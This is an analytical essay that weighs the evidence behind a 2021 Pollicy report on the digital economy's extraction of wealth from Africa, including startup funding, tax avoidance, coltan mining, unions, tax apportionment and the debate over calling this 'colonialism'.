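Among Kenyan companies that raised at least $1 million in 2019, expatriates alone had founded 11, mixed teams four, and Kenyans alone just one, according to TechCabal's *Nudges and shoves*, which the report also cites. Kenya is an extreme case, however. Local founders got 55% of the large deals in Nigeria and 56% in South Africa, according to The Guardian.

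The best continent-wide evidence comes from a much more recent study. *Startups in Africa* (Colonnelli, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,444 startups in 51 countries and matched investment deals from 2010 to 2024 with founders' education and careers. About 80% of deals involved a foreign investor, and roughly two thirds of funded founders were foreign or had studied or worked outside Africa. Founders were much more likely to raise money from countries where they had such connections, yet there was little evidence that foreign or foreign-connected startups did better once funded. This supports the complaint that investors reward familiarity. Two of the researchers work for the World Bank, whose private investment arm helped to pay for the study, but the result is unflattering to foreign investors.

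Their explanation differs from the report's, though. They estimate that three things keep African founders out: too little local capital, too few local entrepreneurs in a position to seek investment, and poor access to foreign investors. In their model, making local capital as available as in Europe would raise startup activity by 13% and the share of local founders from 32% to about 41%. Giving local founders equal access to foreign investors would raise activity by 11% but also make the sector more dependent on foreign money. They also find that startup activity responds to the supply of foreign capital, so driving foreign investors away could leave Africa with fewer startups.

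The report's case study is Jumia, an online retailer often called the Amazon of Africa. It had about 5,000 African workers in 2019, but it was incorporated in Berlin, its French directors worked from Dubai, and its engineers were in Portugal. One of the directors, Sacha Poignonnec, said Africa did not have enough developers. According to Caleb in the technology newsletter *Expatriate As a Service*, Jumia raised over $800 million before its 2019 stock market listing, compared with $75 million for its Nigerian rival Konga. With more than ten times the money, Jumia could afford to sell at a loss for much longer.

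This could well have hurt Konga, but it is hard to describe as taking wealth out of Africa. Jumia lost money every year from its listing through 2024, so its investors, mostly foreign, were subsidising African shoppers. Konga also had important foreign backers, including the Swedish investment company Kinnevik. Poignonnec and his co-founder stepped down in 2022, and their successor moved much of the management from Dubai to Africa.

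### Illicit financial flows

Illicit financial flows, in the narrow sense, are money moved illegally across borders. Iyer and colleagues use the term for ways of reducing tax, many of them legal. For example, a multinational can register its software or brand in a low-tax country and have its African subsidiary pay to use it, which reduces the profit that the African country can tax. Digital companies can reduce their tax more easily than most because they can sell to a country without having an office there.

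The report puts Africa's annual losses from tax avoidance at $50 to 80 billion, citing the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also gives an estimate of $89 billion for capital flight, credited to the UN's Economic Commission for Africa. When Iyer later spoke to Stanford HAI, both figures were presented as "annual tax avoidance losses", but neither is an estimate of tax avoidance. The OECD range covers illicit flows of all kinds. The $89 billion figure matches a 2020 estimate by a different UN body, UNCTAD, and includes the proceeds of crime and corruption as well as money hidden from tax authorities.

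Both figures cover whole economies, and technology companies may account for very little of either. UNCTAD linked at least $40 billion of the outflow in 2015 to exports of minerals and other extractive commodities, mostly gold. The lost tax is also smaller than the outflow. Even if all $89 billion were untaxed profit, a 30% tax would have raised about $27 billion. Iyer and her co-authors say that the losses exceed the development aid Africa receives, which UNCTAD put at around $48 billion a year. The total outflow does exceed that amount, but this estimate of the lost tax is well below it.

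The report uses Uber as its company example. The Centre for International Corporate Tax Accountability and Research, which campaigns against tax avoidance, found that Uber used about 50 Dutch shell companies. In 2019 one of them reported a $4.6 billion loss, despite global operating revenue of more than $5.8 billion. The report attributes $2,086 million, or 36% of that revenue, to "Europe, Middle East and Africa". It gives no separate figure for Africa, and the regional total includes revenue from London and Paris.

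The $2,086 million is also revenue, while companies pay corporate income tax on profit. If a tenth of it came from Africa and a fifth of that was profit, African governments would have been due about $12.5 million at a 30% tax rate. Uber as a whole lost $8.5 billion in 2019, so the true sum may have been lower. This doesn't clear Uber, because shifting profits abroad may save it far more tax in profitable years, and small sums matter to a poor country. But Iyer told Stanford HAI that proper taxation could free Africa from neocolonial control, and most of the money for that would have to come from outside the technology industry.

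### Natural resource mining

Eastern Congo has some of the world's largest deposits of coltan, an ore that contains tantalum. Manufacturers use tantalum in capacitors, components that store charge in phones and other electronics. Demand soared around 2000, and whole communities turned to mining, as did armed groups. In December 2008, a UN report accused foreign companies of financing militias by buying from them. Nokia and Samsung adopted policies against Congolese coltan, but Iyer's report quotes a critic who called such promises impossible to implement.

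Iyer and colleagues write that the drive for profit from coltan has fuelled the largest conflict in modern African history. That is fair if "fuelled" means financed, but coltan did not start the fighting. Congo's two wars began in 1996 and 1998, before the price boom, and grew partly out of the genocide in neighbouring Rwanda. Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra, an economist who surveyed villages in the region, found that when the coltan price jumped in 2000, armed groups settled near the mines and began taxing output. Coltan is easy to tax because it is bulky and hard to hide.

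The chapter's other claim, that exploitative mining leaves African countries unable to build hardware, is much weaker. South Korea mines almost no tantalum, yet it is one of the world's largest makers of memory chips, using imported materials. It has skilled workers, reliable electricity and decades of investment, which Congo lacks. War and plunder have made these harder for Congo to acquire, but it would not gain them by keeping its ore.

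Armed groups still profit from the trade. In April 2024 the M23 rebels, whom UN experts say Rwanda supports, captured Rubaya, a mining area that produces around 15% of the world's coltan. The experts estimated that M23 collected about $800,000 a month in taxes there, and that traders smuggled the ore into Rwanda and mixed it with Rwandan production. Much of the value therefore goes first to an armed group and to traders in a neighbouring African country. The presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington in December 2025, but M23 took the city of Uvira within a week. The rebels still controlled Rubaya in January 2026, when a mine collapse there killed more than 200 people, according to rebel-appointed officials.

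## What Iyer proposes and how the critique has been received, 2021 to 2026

Iyer and colleagues end the Pollicy report with two pages of recommendations. They give no costs, deadlines or order of priority, and often don't say who should act.

| Recommendation | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Stronger trade unions in the digital economy | Workers and unions, with governments updating labour law |
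| More awareness of consumer rights over personal data | Civil society groups |
| Pressure on technology companies over pay gaps, moderation and online abuse | Civil society groups |
| Common digital rules through the African Continental Free Trade Area | National governments, negotiating together |
| A wider Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on cyber security and personal data | The African Union and its member states |
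| Local offices in African countries | Technology companies |
| Technology built on decolonial, anti-capitalist and feminist principles | Developers and the people who use their products |

Some proposals in the individual chapters are more specific. For example, the authors want lending rules that bind every lender and let borrowers claim damages, and they want governments to publish the terms of infrastructure deals with foreign companies.

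Public pressure had one success before the report came out. In May 2021, after months of protest, WhatsApp said it had no plans to limit the app for people who had not accepted its new privacy terms. Awareness by itself probably achieves less, because a shopkeeper who knows exactly what WhatsApp does with her data still can't leave while her customers use it.

### Unions and local offices

Iyer and her co-authors want unions to coordinate across countries and continents. They concede that companies may move work away from countries that protect workers better, a trade-off that such coordination could ease.

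Workers have since begun to organise. In May 2023 more than 150 people who moderated content or trained AI systems for contractors of Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Kenyan data labellers later set up their own association, and in April 2025 unions from several countries launched a global alliance of moderators, also in Nairobi.

Bargaining is harder than organising. A Kenyan employer has to recognise a union only if the union represents a majority of eligible staff, and a freelance labeller may legally have no employer. Meta's moderation work moved from Nairobi to Accra after the Kenyan lawsuits, though that doesn't prove the lawsuits caused the move. By 2025, moderators in Accra were making similar complaints about pay and trauma. Common standards in Kenya and Ghana would have made the move less attractive, but Meta could still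 have gone to Asia.

In her interview with Digital Earth, Iyer suggested that unions might also help remote workers whom foreign companies offer a tenth of an American salary because they live in Africa. The same trade-off applies here, because a company that had to pay everyone equally might have less reason to hire in Africa.

The report's example of a company opening a local office was Twitter, which announced in April 2021 that it would open its first African office in Ghana. The team worked from home until the office opened in Accra in November 2022. Days later Twitter, which Elon Musk had just bought, dismissed nearly all of the team.

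Iyer and colleagues argue that companies without a local presence can avoid paying taxes and training workers. But opening a small office may not lead to much more tax or training. The office can sell advertising for a foreign parent and report hardly any profit of its own. Their tax proposal is meant to solve this problem.

### Taxing a share of worldwide profit

Governments now mostly tax each subsidiary of a multinational as if it were a separate company. Iyer and her co-authors prefer formulary apportionment, which treats the multinational as one company and divides its profit among countries according to where it does business:

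taxable profit in a country = worldwide profit × that country's share of the company's activity

Suppose a company makes $1 billion in profit and has 2% of its sales and 2% of its staff in Kenya. Kenya could tax 2% of the profit, or $20 million, wherever the company books it. At a 30% rate, Kenya would collect $6 million. Under separate taxation, the Kenyan subsidiary might pay a sister company so much to use software and a brand that it reported only $1 million in profit. Kenya would then collect $300,000.

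The authors do not say how to measure a country's share, and this matters a lot for Africa. If the company had 2% of its sales in Kenya but no staff, a formula that weighted sales and staff equally would give Kenya $10 million to tax. A formula based only on sales would give it $20 million. Moderators employed by a contractor might not count as the company's staff, so under the first formula outsourcing could reduce the company's Kenyan tax as well as its wage bill. Kenya's share of sales would also be smaller than its share of users, because advertisers pay less to reach Kenyans than Americans. No formula would raise money from a company with no worldwide profit, such as Uber in 2019.

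Kenya has tried simpler taxes. In 2021 it began charging foreign digital companies 1.5% of their Kenyan sales. The International Monetary Fund called on Kenya to scrap this tax in favour of a global agreement, and *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data*, a 2023 Pollicy paper by Sinha and Zulfa, describes that call as digital colonialism. In December 2024 Kenya replaced the tax with one that treats 10% of such sales as profit and takes 30% of that. If the company in the example had Kenyan sales of $100 million, the old tax would have raised $1.5 million and the new one would raise $3 million. Both amounts are less than $6 million, but the taxes apply even when the company makes a loss, and Kenya can collect them without agreeing a formula with anyone else.

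Formulary apportionment works well only if many countries use it. Otherwise two governments may tax the same profit while other profit goes untaxed. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan to reassign part of the largest companies' profits among countries according to sales, but it never took effect. Iyer and colleagues had complained that African governments failed to oppose rich countries' tax policies as a bloc. In November 2023 the African group did act as a bloc at the United Nations, winning a vote to start work on a tax convention despite opposition from most rich countries. The negotiations are due to finish in 2027.

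### The Malabo Convention and the free trade area

The Malabo Convention needed 15 ratifications to take effect. Iyer and her co-authors counted eight, but dated that figure to September 2018 in one chapter and September 2020 in another. Mauritania became the fifteenth country to ratify, and the treaty came into force in June 2023, nine years after the African Union adopted it.

Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were not among the 15. Nigeria nevertheless fined Meta $220 million under its own laws, which suggests that a determined national regulator matters more than the treaty. The authors partly anticipate this by pointing to a gap between the data protection laws African countries have passed and what governments enforce, and by citing a warning that Kenya's data commissioner lacks independence.

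They also want the treaty to cover digital sovereignty, the ability of a country or region to set the terms for using its data and digital infrastructure. The treaty came into force with its 2014 text. The African Union has addressed the subject in non-binding documents, including a 2022 data policy framework and a 2024 AI strategy.

The free trade area has gone further in its written rules. In February 2024 African leaders adopted its protocol on digital trade, which covers data transfers, data protection and electronic payments. The protocol limits governments' power to require companies to keep data in the country or reveal their source code, with exceptions for the public interest. In 2025 it still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect.

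The protocol exposes a tension in what Iyer and colleagues want. They ask for data to flow more freely between African countries, but they object to its flowing out of Africa, and to trade secrecy that keeps code and data from African governments. Free flows let a Nigerian startup serve Kenyans without building a second data centre, but the startup may well store the data with an American cloud company. The protocol's effect will depend partly on which companies count as African, which is hard to decide in cases like Jumia.

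### From the report to Afrofeminist principles

In her interviews, Iyer focused more on how institutions should act before harm occurs. She told The Good Robot that civil society tends to react after a government has bought a technology, and should instead say what it wants. She proposed auditing AI systems every year for their effects on women and minorities. She acknowledged that this would be difficult because governments often buy technology through deals with foreign countries in which there is "a lot of money to be made". She wasn't sure that a small part of civil society could influence such decisions ("maybe, maybe not"), but thought it had to try.

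Iyer also thinks governments rely too much on punishment. A data protection law may fine a company that breaks it, she told Digital Earth, but there is no programme to help companies comply. Such help matters most for small African firms, which can't afford the kind of lawyers Meta has. It would do less to change a large company that understands the law and finds it cheaper to break it.

Iyer also recommended risk assessments and public consultation in comments to Stanford HAI, and said Africa still had room for visions of the future that are not apocalyptic. She wants people to "make space for joy". She also hoped for a different business model for the internet. She blamed advertising for many of the internet's problems and praised Coil, a company that split each subscriber's monthly payment among the websites they visited. Coil closed in 2023.

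Sinha and Zulfa develop several of these ideas in their principles, which Iyer reviewed. The paper starts from Afrofeminism, feminism based on African women's experience, including the effects of colonialism. It does not cite the 2021 report, but its section on extractivism covers data and Congolese cobalt, and it returns to the low pay of Sama's workers in Nairobi.

Its recommendations on risk are more detailed than the report's. Governments would assess an AI system before and after deployment, and periodically from then on, weighing its benefits against its burdens. They would tell the public what they planned to use, and public debate would influence whether they went ahead. The authors suggest commissions drawn from several groups to guide the assessments, because most governments lack the skills to carry them out. They do not say how to weigh a large benefit to most people against a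 serious harm to a few, which is often the hardest part. A digital identity system, for example, might speed up services for most citizens but cut some rural women off from health care.

The paper also criticises consent as a basis for data protection. Someone who must accept a contract to earn money or get medical care has little real choice, and a clearer consent request doesn't change that. Sinha and Zulfa therefore favour collective arrangements, such as data trusts, in which a body manages people's data on their behalf. A trust could negotiate terms that no individual could, but it would still need members whose data a company could not easily do without.

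### Citations and reception

The Stanford HAI interview of August 2022 is one of the fuller published discussions of the report. Iyer explained the nine methods and applied them to AI, but the interviewer did not challenge her figures, including the claim about white founders in Kenya. Stanford was not independent of the report either, since another of its centres had helped pay for it and had made Iyer a fellow.

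*Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022), a collection of case studies from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, includes an entry on Pollicy. Three sentences in the entry describe the report's contents without assessing them. Abeba Birhane, whose work on algorithmic colonisation Iyer had earlier summarised, was one of the collection's ten authors. This passing mention shows only that researchers in the field knew of the report.

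Academic reviews can exclude such work through their selection criteria. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, in *Colonialismo digital* (2026), reviewed 51 studies of digital colonialism but left out reports published outside academic channels, so Pollicy's was not eligible. Researchers at institutions in the Global North led 36 of the 51. Yet Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, argues that digital rights activists from the Global South have helped develop the critique. Citation counts may therefore understate the influence of groups like Pollicy, though they can't show how large that influence is.

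There is no well-known published critique of the report itself, but scholars have debated the wider thesis, and many of their objections apply to the report too.

### Whether "colonialism" is the right word

Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord object that technology companies do not use the physical violence that characterised colonialism. They think "data extractivism" describes the exploitation well enough. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, reply that violence was only one of colonialism's methods, alongside law and scientific data collection. In their view, colonialism's defining feature was a few people's claim to the world's resources. They accept that physical violence plays a smaller part today.

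This reply keeps the word "colonialism" by broadening its meaning. Couldry and Mejias say that data colonialism can happen anywhere, because companies can turn anyone's life into data. By that definition, a Norwegian Instagram user is colonised on much the same basis as a Kenyan one. They add that the consequences are worse in places still affected by colonial rule, but their general theory does not explain that difference, which a report about Africa needs to do.

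García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo find three uses of "digital colonialism" in the literature. Some writers compare taking data to taking land or labour. Others describe a new colonial order led by technology companies, and a third group sees digital technology as directly continuing colonial rule. The reviewers would keep the term only for the third use, and would call the first "data extractivism".

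Iyer and her co-authors use "imperialism" in their title but already prefer "extractivism" for their main idea. Their coltan chapter fits the third use best, because the ore, the foreign buyers and the violence are all real. Their comparison of tax avoidance with the sacking of Benin is a poor parallel. They do not answer the objection about violence, which the Benin example invites.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac's *Decolonial AI* (2020), one of the Pollicy team's own sources, lists grand historical narratives of injustice and "speaking for the oppressed" among the pitfalls of decolonial theory. The team say they interviewed experts but do not mention interviewing moderators, borrowers or refugees.

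The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, an essay on books that describe technology companies as empires, accepts that the word "empire" can rouse people against injustice but doubts that it explains much. Most of Pollicy's recommendations, such as a union or a fairer tax formula, would be just as useful whether or not the problem is called colonial.

### African choice and benefit

The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whose criticism Couldry and Mejias summarise, warns that loose talk of colonialism presents formerly colonised countries as victims without any power to act. The Ideas Letter essay similarly argues that empires usually ruled and traded through local middlemen, and that colonial trade was an exchange, however unequal and bloody. Today's users also get things they value from their phones, including entertainment, convenience and contact with other people.

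Iyer and colleagues anticipate part of this, acknowledging that outsourcing creates jobs and that African companies use extractive methods too. Iyer told Digital Earth that remote work lets Africans earn good salaries without a visa, and that social media had helped feminists organise. But her report contains little about what users gain, and without that it is impossible to tell whether a service leaves them worse off overall.

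However, a service can benefit its users and still have unfair terms. If a service is worth $10 a month to a user and the company could provide it for $1, there is $9 to divide between them, and the user can gain even if the company takes nearly all of it. People who stay on WhatsApp prefer it to leaving, but they might choose a rival with better privacy terms if it had as many users.

The essay also argues that users share in the companies' profits, because more than half of Americans own technology shares directly or through their pensions. Few Africans own such shares, so for Africa this point supports Iyer's complaint about where the money goes.

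### Whether digital sovereignty would help

In *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026), an essay for Oxford's area studies school, Bulelani Jili (misprinted as "Jani" in the byline) argues from research in Kenya that pursuing digital sovereignty can deepen dependence. Jili describes training programmes that the Kenyan government presents as steps towards independence, but that bring foreign technology companies into public institutions and prepare Kenyans for lower-value jobs. Jili says African governments have some power, but negotiate within limits that others largely set.

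This is a serious problem if the goal is sovereignty, but less so for the trainees. A programme can raise their wages and still leave Kenya just as dependent on foreign platforms. To show that the programme deepened this dependence, Jili would need to compare Kenya with what would have happened without it, perhaps by looking at a country with the same foreign platforms but fewer skilled workers.

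Gagliardone (2026), in *Flows Before Borders*, questions whether owning data would achieve much. South Africa's 2021 draft data policy stated that "data generated in South Africa shall be the property of South Africa". The final 2024 version praised the free flow of data across borders. Corporate lobbying may explain the change, but Gagliardone thinks the draft was flawed anyway, because data is valuable mainly to those who can use it, and the largest technology companies could manage without South Africa's data.

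He suggests that African countries instead pool particular kinds of data, such as health, farming and language data, to solve problems that none could solve alone. Some African researchers already train language models on families of languages because there is too little text in each language. His proposal is similar to the cooperation that Iyer and colleagues want from the free trade area, but more specific.

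Sovereignty can also give a repressive government more control over its citizens. The Ideas Letter essay notes that the most effective efforts to confine the internet within national borders have come from authoritarian states. *Dissent and Resistance to Silicon Valley AI Narratives* (Timcke, Hlomani and colleagues, 2023) says that some African governments block platforms and use disinformation laws to suppress dissent.

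Iyer and her co-authors anticipate this objection more fully than any other. They warn about China spreading its model of state control to African dictators, and about hate speech laws that threaten free expression and burden local companies more than large foreign ones. They want the Malabo Convention broadened to protect access to information, particularly against internet shutdowns. But a government that would shut down the internet may also ignore a treaty, and they do not say who would enforce it.

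Their proposal for local offices carries the same risk. In June 2021, the month the report came out, Nigeria suspended Twitter after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. The government lifted the ban seven months later, saying Twitter had agreed to register in Nigeria, appoint a local representative and pay tax there. Iyer and colleagues wanted companies to do much of this, but Nigerians lost access to the platform while their government bargained for it. In July 2022 West Africa's regional court ruled the ban unlawful.
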